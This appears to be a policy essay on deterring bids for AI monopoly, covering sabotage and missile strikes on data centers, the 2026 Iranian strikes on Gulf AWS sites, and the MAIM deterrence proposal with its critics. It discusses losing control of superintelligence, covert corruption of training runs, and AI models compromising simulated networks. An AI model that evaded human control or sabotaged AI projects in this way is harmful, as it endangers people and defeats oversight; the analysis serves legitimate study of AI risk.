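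Fear of losing control of AI could also lead to attacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, predicts that leaders who understand the threat will probably be willing to use limited military force against rogue AI projects. The draft treats narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed, and requires them to stop once the threat is gone. Such an attack would enforce a ban that the attacker had also accepted, rather than protect its position against a rival. But the state under attack might not believe in the danger, and might see the attack only as an attempt to keep it weak.

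Leaders may also remain unsure what to believe. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence") finds that uncertainty could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or could discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how near the danger is. The nuclear cases include both responses. American officials in 1964 were unsure what a Chinese bomb would change and chose to wait, while Israel attacked Iraq's reactor in 1981 before it could know what Iraq would do with it.

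Keeping leaders ignorant would also be dangerous. Rendall and his co-authors warn that officials who dismiss superintelligence may also underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. Leaders may not stay ignorant, either. In the RAND exercises, Predd and colleagues found that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to act. A government that first took AGI seriously during a crisis would have little time to check whether its fears were justified or to negotiate.

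Company heads and the American president already say in public that the winner of the AI race will dominate, and foreign governments can hear them, so keeping quiet about the idea is hardly possible now. Advisers can still be careful about how certain they sound. Telling a government that the first state to build AGI will rule the world, without adding that nuclear deterrence may well survive, overstates what anyone knows and makes war more likely.

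## What sabotage and strikes could do to an AI project

Attacking a rival's AI project is worth the risk only if the attack delays the project long enough to matter. The length of the delay depends on which parts the attacker can reach and how quickly the owner can replace or restore them.

### The parts of a project

The times in this table are rough. They assume that the owner has the money to rebuild and is free to do so.

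| Part | Can an attack destroy it? | Time to replace | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Yes, along with the building | Months or longer, depending on supply | Chips at other sites |
| Chip factories | Yes | Several years | Chips already delivered |
| Data centers | Yes | Up to three years, less with a spare site | Other sites |
| Power and cooling | Yes | Weeks to many months | Usually the chips |
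| Staff | In part | Years for the most experienced | Colleagues, records and AI tools |
| Trained models | Only by reaching every copy | Hours from a copy, otherwise a new training run | Copies elsewhere |
| Research knowledge | Hardly at all | Little to replace | Papers, code and what people remember |

Buildings and chips are the easiest parts to destroy. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. An owner rebuilding after an attack would already have the land and the plans, but would need new chips. In *Data Centres at the Core* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co values large projects at about $30 billion without their chips and up to $60 billion with them, so chips can be half the value an attacker destroys. Chips are also scarce, so the owner might not be able to replace them quickly, even with enough money.

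The delay to the project could still be much shorter than the time needed to rebuild. AI companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and a company that lost its main training site could cut those services and use the chips for training. A government that thought the project vital could order other companies to hand over chips. Destroying a site that took two years to build might therefore delay the project by only a few months.

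Damage to power or cooling equipment can shut down a data center without harming its chips. The owner can restart it after replacing the equipment, so this kind of attack usually delays the project less than destroying the building would. It also does less lasting harm, which might make the victim less likely to respond with force.

A finished model is very hard to destroy because developers can keep copies of it. An unfinished model is also fairly safe, because developers save their progress during training and lose only the work since the last save if a sudden shutdown occurs.

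Secret tampering could delay a project longer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that hackers or insiders could degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The results of training are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, so the developers might blame their own methods and lose months looking for the fault. For the same reason, the attacker might never learn whether its sabotage had worked or whether the model would have performed poorly anyway.

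Killing researchers would be an extreme step, and thousands of people at competing companies already know much of what those researchers know. People who had built a system once could probably rebuild it faster. As AI takes over more of the research, in what is called an intelligence recursion, a project will depend less on particular people and more on its chips, which would make data centers more important targets.

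### The strikes on Gulf data centers

The best evidence of how data centers fare under attack comes from the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf after the war had begun, and nobody there was bidding for an AI monopoly.

Before sunrise on 1 March, the day after the war started, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon Web Services' cloud data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from RUSI, a defence think tank in London. Analysts believe this was the first deliberate military strike on commercial data centers.

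The Iranian drone strikes on AWS data centers damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from fire suppression damaged some equipment. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate data centers with their own power, cooling and network links, and designs the region to keep working if one zone fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, and one in Bahrain. Storage, databases and basic computing services failed. Three large UAE banks, two payment companies and the ride and delivery app Careem had disruptions.

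At the end of April, Amazon still expected recovery to take several months, and 37 services in the UAE remained disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports that on 15 September the company said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. Amazon was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for restoring service.

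Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that by September most affected customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Customers who had kept their data only at the lost sites could not recover it. An AI developer would probably be among the better prepared, since it would have good reason to keep its models in more than one place.

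The March strikes may not explain all the losses in Bahrain, because Iran attacked it again. A drone reportedly hit an Amazon site there on 1 April. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain facility with cruise missiles. Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported this before anyone had confirmed it. Satellite images later showed damage to two sites. The effect of the March strikes is clearer in the UAE, because the known later strikes on Amazon were in Bahrain. A handful of cheap drones put one UAE zone out of service for more than six months.

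A frontier AI project might recover faster. Amazon could send customers to other regions and had little reason to rush expensive equipment back into a war zone. A government that believed it was in a race for superintelligence would feel much more urgency to rebuild.

### Why Iran attacked them

Iran gave a different reason for each attack on Amazon's data centers in Bahrain. In March, its Fars News Agency said the aim was to find out how the centers supported enemy military and intelligence work, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). The Revolutionary Guard called the April strike retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. In July, Iran said it was responding to the American bombing of a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to Tom's Hardware's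 *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*.

The military explanation has some basis. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, and Kahn notes reports that it used Anthropic's AI model Claude for intelligence and target identification during the strikes on Iran. But RUSI's analysts think Iran almost certainly did not know whether these particular buildings held any military work. They suggest that Iran may also have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, hurt American technology companies and disrupt daily life.

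A simpler explanation, from a researcher at Georgia Tech, is that Iran may have hit data centers because they are large, fragile and have no air defences of their own. It launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, but only four are known to have struck data centers in the first weeks. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, thinks Iran instead hoped to create doubt about the UAE's plans to build AI infrastructure. Even if he is right, Iran was trying to punish a neighbour, not to stop a country that was about to dominate the world with AI.

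On 31 March Iran widened its threats, naming American companies including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia as targets. It also threatened the data center that OpenAI planned in Abu Dhabi under its Stargate programme, as Atalan notes in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*. On 2 April Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. Dubai's government denied it, and Atalan reports only limited shrapnel damage to an Oracle building after an interception. Earlier, on 11 March, a missile that was apparently American or Israeli had hit a data center in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah.

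### What changed afterwards

Insurers quickly raised prices and reduced coverage. *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that a policy covering $100 million of war damage in the region cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million by early April. The most coverage a developer could buy for one data center fell from $3 billion to about $100 million. With that limit, a site worth tens of billions of dollars would be almost uninsured against war. Governments could cover the loss themselves, but a private company would have to consider whether to build there at all.

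Builders stayed in the Gulf. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, reports that work continued on a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and that in September its developer still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts by the end of the year. But OpenAI had not signed a lease there, and the UAE was considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Some customers in the Gulf also asked Indian companies to host their work. Soliman's judgement in May that Iran had failed looks broadly right, though the strikes made some companies more cautious.

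### How concentrated the targets are

In November 2026 the largest AI data center was at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon provides computing for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates its capacity at 1,037 megawatts. The next largest were Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at 824. Each of the three could draw more electricity than the city of San Diego uses on average. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

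Companies build such large sites partly because they make it easier to train more capable models. But Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI Data Center* that the large sites it tracks held only about 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. If an attacker destroyed all of them, roughly three quarters of that capacity would remain, though it would be scattered among many owners and countries and harder to use for one big training run.

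An attacker that feared American superintelligence in general would also need to stop more than one company. New Carlisle serves Anthropic and Abilene serves OpenAI, so destroying either site would leave an American competitor at work. The attacker would have to hit many sites on American soil, which would look much more like the start of a war than hitting one.

Attacking after a project has succeeded would be even harder. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The places that could run a finished superintelligence would therefore be smaller, more numerous and less visible than the place that produced it. This gives a frightened rival a reason to attack early, when it knows least about whether the project will work.

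### How well a project could protect itself

Dispersal is probably the most useful defence. AWS had spread its UAE region over three zones, but Iran hit two of them in one morning during the Gulf strikes. Copies in other countries worked much better. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) quotes a computer scientist who considers distant copies the cheapest way to protect data. Chips are harder to disperse, because training one model across distant sites requires very fast connections and may be slower. Each extra copy of a model also gives spies another place to steal it from.

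Burying a data center protects the chips as well as the data, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. It would be hard to cool and even harder to enlarge. Saboteurs could interfere during the long construction, and hackers and disloyal staff would remain a danger afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state could not reliably protect a monopoly project this way.

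Jones cites a lower estimate from Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas. Hall thinks a hardened underground data center costs about twice as much as one on the surface and takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. Most of his clients want small facilities, though, and his prices leave out power, cooling and servers, so his experience may not apply to a site the size of New Carlisle.

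Money may be less of an obstacle than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. If burial doubled the cost of everything except the chips, a $60 billion project would cost $90 billion, less than half of the $220 billion that Amazon alone planned to spend in 2026, mostly on infrastructure. Time is the larger problem. If the record for computing power at one site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about sixfold during an 18-month delay. A state might do better to bury a smaller site that holds copies of its models and enough chips to run them.

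Air defence would help most against weak attackers. Gulf air defences stopped the vast majority of Iranian missiles and drones, but the few that got through caused lasting damage. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by Kahn, suggested that data centers in the region might need their own missile defence. Such defences would be less effective against a great power. Hendrycks and his co-authors think no defence can currently protect a surface data center from hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre and fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Air defence could still force an attacker to use more missiles, which would make it harder to present the strike as limited.

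Cheaper measures protect against fewer kinds of attack. A company that sells blast-proof panels told Fattah and colleagues that walls and protection for servers add about 5 to 7 percent to a data center's cost. These might stop shrapnel or a truck bomb, but not a cruise missile. Backup power protects against attacks on the electricity grid. In two recent incidents described by Colgan and colleagues, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on their own power, though they could not do so indefinitely without more fuel.

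Tighter security against spies and saboteurs would slow the project. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a large share of the top researchers in an American superintelligence project would have to be Chinese nationals. Excluding them would reduce the risk of infiltration but would also remove people the project needs. Staff also get less done when they work on isolated networks with strict limits on what each can see. A rival could therefore delay the project somewhat without attacking, if fear of an attack led the project to adopt slow and expensive precautions.

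### What AI changes for saboteurs

AI is making it much easier to break into computer networks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access.

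An operation like Stuxnet once needed a large team of rare experts. If AI can do much of their work, more states could attempt sabotage, and each could attack many companies at once. An AI project depends on power companies, builders and equipment makers, and some of them will have weaker security than the project.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses, and the leading project would usually have the better AI. Open-weight models trail the leading models by roughly four to seven months in hacking ability, so a rival that relied on them would be attacking with tools the leader had already had time to prepare for. A rival could still succeed, because the defender has to fix its weaknesses before the attacker finds one, and some repairs are slow.

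To delay a project by months, a saboteur who breaks in must also cause damage that takes months to repair, but a developer can often restore deleted code or a corrupted model from a backup. AI will probably make minor sabotage much more common. It is less clear whether AI will make long delays easier to cause, since these usually require physical damage or tampering that nobody notices for a long time.

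### Delay gained and war risked

An attacker has to weigh the months it gains against the chance of starting a war. The comparison below illustrates this tradeoff with invented figures.

Suppose one cyberattack delays the leader by two months and carries a 1 percent chance of war. The attacker could repeat it three times, but the victim would grow angrier and better at tracing the source, so suppose the risk doubles each time, to 2, 4 and 8 percent. The chance that at least one of the four attacks leads to war is then about 14 percent. Now suppose missile strikes delay the leader by nine months and carry a 20 percent chance of war. Even without a wider war, the victim would retaliate by bombing the attacker's data centers, delaying the attacker's project by six months.

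| Attack | Delay to the leader | Delay to the attacker | Net gain | Chance of war | Chance of war per month gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cyberattack | 2 months | None | 2 months | 1% | 0.5% |
| Four cyberattacks | 8 months | None | 8 months | 14% | 1.8% |
| Missile strikes | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months | 20% | 6.7% |

The missile strikes cause the longest delay, but once retaliation is counted they gain much less than the four cyberattacks, and they carry a higher risk. The figures favour the cyberattacks by assuming that the fourth works as well as the first, even though the victim would have had three chances to improve its defences.

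Whether any of these attacks is worthwhile depends on how much the attacker fears war compared with its rival's monopoly. If the attacker thinks war would be ten times as bad as the monopoly, a single cyberattack is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a monopoly by more than 10 percentage points. Neither of the other options is worthwhile, even if it were certain to prevent the monopoly.

A government that expected the monopoly to destroy it might think war only twice as bad as the monopoly. Four cyberattacks would then have to lower the chance of a monopoly by nearly 30 percentage points, and missile strikes by 40. A delay of eight months might be enough to do that if the leading project were seven months ahead, but a net gain of three months probably would not.

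## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal for deterrence by sabotage

If states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI monopoly, they may decide not to make one. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a proposal on this idea and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed Scale AI at the time, which supplies training data to AI developers. MAIM was part of a larger strategy that also included keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states, and making the United States more competitive, partly by relying less on Taiwan for chips.

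Six months later, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answered critics and clarified several points. Adam Khoja, also of the Center for AI Safety, thought the essay might be a better argument for AI deterrence than the original paper.

### The argument

A state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it may be able to dominate every other country. If the state loses control, the AI itself may threaten every country, including the one that built it. Other states therefore have reason to stop the project even if they cannot tell which of these will happen.

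A state that kept control of a superintelligence might also leave its rivals alone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that no rival could count on this, which is another instance of the commitment problem. American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, for example.

The possibility of losing control gives more states a reason to object. Britain or Japan might feel safe if the United States controlled a superintelligence, but they would have no protection if the United States lost control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a state's allies to be gravely concerned if it began an intelligence recursion, because humans would then supervise very little of the work.

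Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could sabotage a rival's AI project by attacking data centers and poorly protected company networks, or by blocking supplies of advanced chips for months or years. The project could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it needs for the race.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will disable AI projects that threaten them, and they call MAIM the default regime. They think it already describes the present situation because the great powers can wreck one another's AI projects, whether or not they have planned to. They also recommend making this shared vulnerability clearer and less likely to lead to war, and say they are not advocating attacks.

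The description is harder to defend than the recommendation. Delaney treats the description as a forecast of what great powers will do once they fear for their survival. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published the same week as the paper, is closer to this reading, arguing that MAIM will become the default as nations recognize the possibility. A forecast fits the evidence better, because no state is known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project to prevent a monopoly. States may be able to disable one another's projects but not yet have considered doing so, in which case the ability would not deter anyone.

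Hendrycks and Khoja also defend sabotage as self-defence. They argue that a state seeking total dominance is already coercing everyone else, so its rivals may treat the attempt as an act of war. They admit that few people see it this way today, but expect opinion to change as the danger becomes clearer. MAD, they point out, would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They call such sabotage "preemptive" rather than preventive because they regard the project itself as an imminent threat.

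### The escalation ladder

Under MAIM, states would begin with mild measures and move to harsher ones only if those failed, a sequence strategists call an escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues describe five rungs.

The lowest rung is espionage, which does not delay a rival's project but makes every higher rung possible. A state has to know what the project is doing before it can decide whether to interfere, and which buildings, people and computers matter. Hendrycks and colleagues think that at most AI companies a spy would need only one undiscovered flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software.

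The next rung is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders, some of them perhaps blackmailed, could tamper with the training data, the AI model or the factories that make the chips. Stuxnet is the precedent. Covert sabotage gains time with little risk of war, but it is a poor warning because the victim may never notice it.

On the third rung, the attacker acts openly and might use a cyberattack to shut down a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant. The victim can see that somebody has attacked it, and the attacker can say why and what would make it stop attacking.

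The fourth rung is a kinetic strike on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think some leaders would consider one if all else failed, but that it would probably be unnecessary. They want states to develop better cyberattacks against dangerous AI projects, so that no government has to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing.

The highest level of escalation is wider hostilities. A state that could not stop the project directly might threaten targets unrelated to AI, such as military bases or ports. The crisis would then follow the escalation ladders that nuclear powers already have, which can end in nuclear war.

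Hendrycks and Khoja also see the ladder as a means of communication. A state can use a mild attack to warn the other side that it has crossed a line and that worse may follow, while giving it a chance to stop. They think early attacks can do this even if talks have failed to make the line clear.

### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Without safeguards, sabotage of rival states' AI projects could easily go wrong. A state might misread an attack, hit the wrong building or kill thousands of people. The paper proposes measures against each danger.

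Rivals should first agree on the rungs of the escalation ladder, or at least make them widely known. Suppose China shut down a power plant that supplied an American AI project. American commanders might think that China was preparing to invade Taiwan. They would be less likely to make this mistake if both governments already knew that such an attack was a standard response to a forbidden AI project.

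States also need to know what is forbidden. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the main red line, and they distinguish it from current research, in which people use AI as an assistant. They reject "AGI" as a red line because the term is too vague to guide anyone's behaviour. But they think states could start with an inexact red line and use regular talks to clarify what they would tolerate.

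Another measure is to build large data centers in remote places. The superpowers put many of their missile silos far from big cities, partly so that an attack on the silos would kill fewer people. Remote data centers would likewise limit deaths, and they would make the threat of a strike more believable, since a government would be less reluctant to bomb an isolated building than one in a suburb.

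The most unusual measure is for states to leave their AI projects open to attack. It is modeled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against long-range missiles to two sites each, later reduced to one. A country that could stop its enemy's missiles might be tempted to strike first, so each side was safer if both remained vulnerable. Similarly, a state that buried its data centers would seem to be preparing to finish its project whatever its rivals did, which would give them a reason to attack before the bunkers were ready.

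Hendrycks and Khoja apply this advice only to hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. Guards and ordinary computer security would presumably be acceptable, and the larger strategy requires them because it aims to keep AI away from terrorists. Ideally, then, a data center would be secure against criminals but still vulnerable to sabotage by a great power. In a RAND study, Burdette and Demelash gave the opposite advice, to harden and disperse data centers. States can accept vulnerability for a long time but may change their minds. The ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, lasted 30 years until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build them.

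Rivals must also be able to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary service, because a frightened state that could not tell them apart might attack both. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand more openness. They cite as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to look for military preparations.

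Inspections would give better evidence than spying, but a human inspector inside an AI company might learn valuable secrets. The paper suggests having an AI system examine the code and commands on site instead and report only whether the project was keeping to its declared limits. Hendrycks and colleagues call this speculative. Another method, location verification, would let other states confirm that advanced chips are where their owner says they are.

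Finally, states could install off-switches under joint control, so that they could shut down a dangerous project without hacking or bombing it. Using one would be much safer than a missile strike, and states could reverse the shutdown if their fear proved mistaken.

All these measures depend on governments responding to threats. A terrorist group might not, so Hendrycks and colleagues also want to stop chip smuggling.

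### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the comparison to MAD in MAIM's name is mainly a teaching aid. The two differ in most of their details.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Nuclear retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before an AI project succeeds |
| Main targets | Cities, industry and armed forces | Training runs, data centers and their power supply |
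| What makes the threat work | Weapons that survive a first strike | A rival project that remains within reach |
| Need to identify the attacker | Yes | Not for the sabotage to cause delay |
| What it must prevent | Nuclear war | A recursion or a bid for monopoly, and a war over either |
| How long it must last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify limits on AI |

The most important difference is in the first row. Under MAD, a state that launches a nuclear attack can destroy its enemy's cities, but it will then lose its own. The threat works because the attacker would suffer too much even if its attack succeeded. MAIM is meant to stop the AI project from succeeding. Political scientists call the first approach deterrence by punishment and the second deterrence by denial.

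A calculation with invented numbers shows how denial could deter. Suppose a state values an AI monopoly at 100, the present balance at 40 and a failed bid at 20. If its rivals have a chance q of stopping the bid, the bid is worth

100(1 − q) + 20q = 100 − 80q

This is less than 40 if q is above 75 percent, so the rivals would need to be very good at sabotage. Suppose instead that an unstopped bid has a 20 percent chance of ending in loss of control, which the state values at −100. The unstopped bid is then worth only 60, and the rivals can deter it if their sabotage has more than a 50 percent chance of success. MAIM therefore works best on governments that already doubt they can control the AI they are building.

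Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is apt, though American officials variously estimated that the strikes of June 2025 delayed the programme by a few months to years. If the lowest estimates are right, sabotage of an AI project would have to cause a longer delay or be repeatable, unless the project was only a few months ahead of its rivals.

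MAD also requires a country to know who attacked it, or it may retaliate against the wrong one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not, because a state that expects somebody to ruin its project has reason not to start. They are right about the delay that sabotage causes, but the victim of an anonymous attack doesn't know whom to negotiate with, so a state that wants an agreement will at some point have to admit what it has done.

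MAIM would operate alongside MAD. Nuclear weapons would still discourage the victim of a cyberattack from responding with all-out war, and MAIM would help preserve nuclear deterrence by preventing the one kind of AI project that might undermine it.

### A recursion and the response to it

In June 2025 Schmidt said that a rival about six months behind the United States, on realising it might never catch up, would have to consider bombing American data centers (Fortune, 2025). Under MAIM, several steps should come before such an attack.

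Suppose that China is the rival and that an American company with a six-month lead hands all its research over to AI systems, with its government's support. Suppose also that this makes progress ten times faster and that the company would need a year at this speed to reach superintelligence. If Chinese research continued at its old pace, the American lead would grow by nine months every month, reaching 15 months after one month and 24 after two.

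In the first few weeks, Chinese spies learn that the company's staff no longer choose or check most of the experiments. Beijing privately tells Washington that this crosses a red line and asks to send inspectors. If Washington halts the recursion and lets them in, the crisis ends on the lowest rung. Under the proposal, it would be better still if Washington had foreseen this and never allowed the recursion to begin.

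Suppose instead that Washington denies everything. In the second month, Chinese hackers corrupt a training run, and the company loses five weeks looking for a fault in its own code. The sabotage gains China some time, but the Americans do not know it was a warning.

In the fourth month, China shuts down the cooling system at the company's main data center. This time it admits responsibility and promises to stop its sabotage as soon as the recursion stops. Washington could accept inspections, sabotage Chinese data centers in return, or move the project underground, though moving it would take years and divert money from research. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that responded to warnings by hardening its project would confirm its rivals' worst suspicions, and that the rivals could then justifiably consider harsher measures.

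If the recursion continued, China might announce that it would destroy the data center with conventional missiles on a certain date. The staff could leave, and few other people would die if the site was remote. But China would be bombing a nuclear power, and the United States might retaliate against something more valuable than a data center. Each government would then have to decide whether AI was worth risking a much larger war.

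The same steps could happen with the roles reversed. A companion article in Time describes a scenario in which Beijing overtakes American companies and comes close to a recursion. According to the article, the United States might then rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, and Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond similarly to an American project. Putin has little chance of getting superintelligence first, so Russia would lose less than China or the United States if everyone's projects were vulnerable.

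The warnings help only if they arrive in time. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. With a year, China could try each rung of the escalation ladder and wait for a response, but with three months it would have to start on a higher rung or take several at once.

### How the standoff is supposed to end

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move from threats of sabotage to a form of deterrence that they can verify.

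In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty. Each state spies on its rivals and prepares to sabotage them. But spying is unreliable, and a state that is unsure what its rival is doing may attack unnecessarily. Both sides would therefore gain from inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would accept inspections without a strong reason, but think fear of sabotage could provide one. As inspections improved, they would supplement spying and allow more precise limits, including red lines well short of a recursion.

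Sabotage would still be useful after states reached an agreement. If two states promise to halt a type of research, each will worry that the other is continuing in secret. The promise is more believable if each can detect a violation and disable the project responsible. MAIM could reduce the commitment problem by letting states stop a rival from gaining overwhelming power, instead of trusting it not to use that power.

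None of this requires an end to AI development. States could continue with less risky methods while avoiding recursion and bids for monopoly.

The Cold War offers some evidence that deterrence can lead to cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted limits on their main nuclear weapons, and later allowed inspections on each other's territory. But the first limits came in 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. If the recursion is only a few years away, governments would have to move from threats to inspections much faster than the United States and the Soviet Union did.

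### Variants and the position in 2026

Some proposals use deterrence to protect AI projects instead of leaving them open to sabotage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses MAIM alongside a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that the United States commit itself to responses such as economic sanctions if another state steals American models or attacks American AI infrastructure. A detailed, mostly classified policy would guide officials, while a short public statement would leave rivals less certain of the response.

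A policy like that is hard to combine with MAIM. If the United States threatened to punish sabotage of its own projects while preparing to sabotage China's, the vulnerability would not be mutual, and Beijing would have little reason to accept the arrangement. The article in Time has a similar problem because it presents MAIM partly as a way for the United States to keep its strategic advantage.

Other versions would require more of the states that adopt them. Clark describes a list of possible American strategies in which "deterrence" means the United States also halts its own frontier development above certain thresholds. A multi-sovereign version of MAIM would go further and gather most of the world's advanced computing power at a few sites under an international body. A large enough minority of member states could switch the sites off remotely, and individual states could still bomb them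 as a last resort. This would give smaller countries some power to stop a dangerous project. But the great powers would first have to hand over most of their best chips, and governments willing to do that would probably need deterrence less.

Schmidt's more recent remarks have emphasised competition. In an interview in March 2026, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said that recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet" and that scientists did not agree on how to achieve it. He wanted the United States to win the AI race and was not suggesting "slowing anything down". He did not mention MAIM, but his position is consistent with it if winning means staying ahead without seeking a monopoly. He was careful to call China a competitor and not an enemy. He also thought it might take an AI disaster, which he hoped would be small, to get American and Chinese leaders to meet and discuss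 the dangers they share.

Four months later, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying the companies were close to fully automating AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider the clearest reason for sabotage. The signatories asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends in a report on the letter that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare ways of verifying limits. These talks could produce some of the inspections MAIM needs without either government first threatening the other's data centers.

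## Whether threats of sabotage would deter

MAIM prevents a bid for AI monopoly only if the threat of sabotage persuades a government not to make one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, doubts that it would. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) he took seven conditions for successful deterrence from earlier research on the subject and applied them to the proposal:

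1. The state cannot do what its rival fears without crossing the red line.
2. The rival can see whether the state has crossed it.
3. Both sides know roughly where the line is.
4. The rival is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the state would gain.
7. The state's leaders weigh costs and benefits before they act.

His example of ordinary deterrence is the American effort to prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China could not invade without crossing the red line, and American satellites would detect the fleet gathering. The main doubts are whether an American president would fight and how much harm China would accept to gain the island, whereas with MAIM the red line itself is also in doubt.

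### Where the red line would fall

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the main red line at an intelligence recursion. Abecassis objects that this is about the latest point at which a rival could react. MAIM would allow AI that writes software on its own, and a recursion might make such AI capable of designing a cyberweapon against a nuclear arsenal before foreign spies had reported what was happening.

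An earlier line is hard to draw. Training a model to be the best at programming will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can make a finished model more capable with further training or better tools. A ban on every model that might make a recursion possible would therefore forbid much of the ordinary progress that MAIM is supposed to allow.

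A state could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. The last steps would matter most, because the work people still do limits the overall speed. The table assumes that AI does its share of the work instantly.

| Share of research that people still do | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 20% | 5 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
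| 5% | 20 times |
| 1% | 100 times |

A company doing research at ten times its old speed could truthfully deny that the research was fully automated. It could then double its speed by automating another twentieth of the work, which a spy might not notice.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can deter without being exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot.

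These examples show that red lines don't have to be exact. But in the military examples, both sides would notice the forbidden act, such as a blackout or a jet crossing a border, and the uncertainty is about the response. Two governments might disagree about whether a recursion had happened at all.

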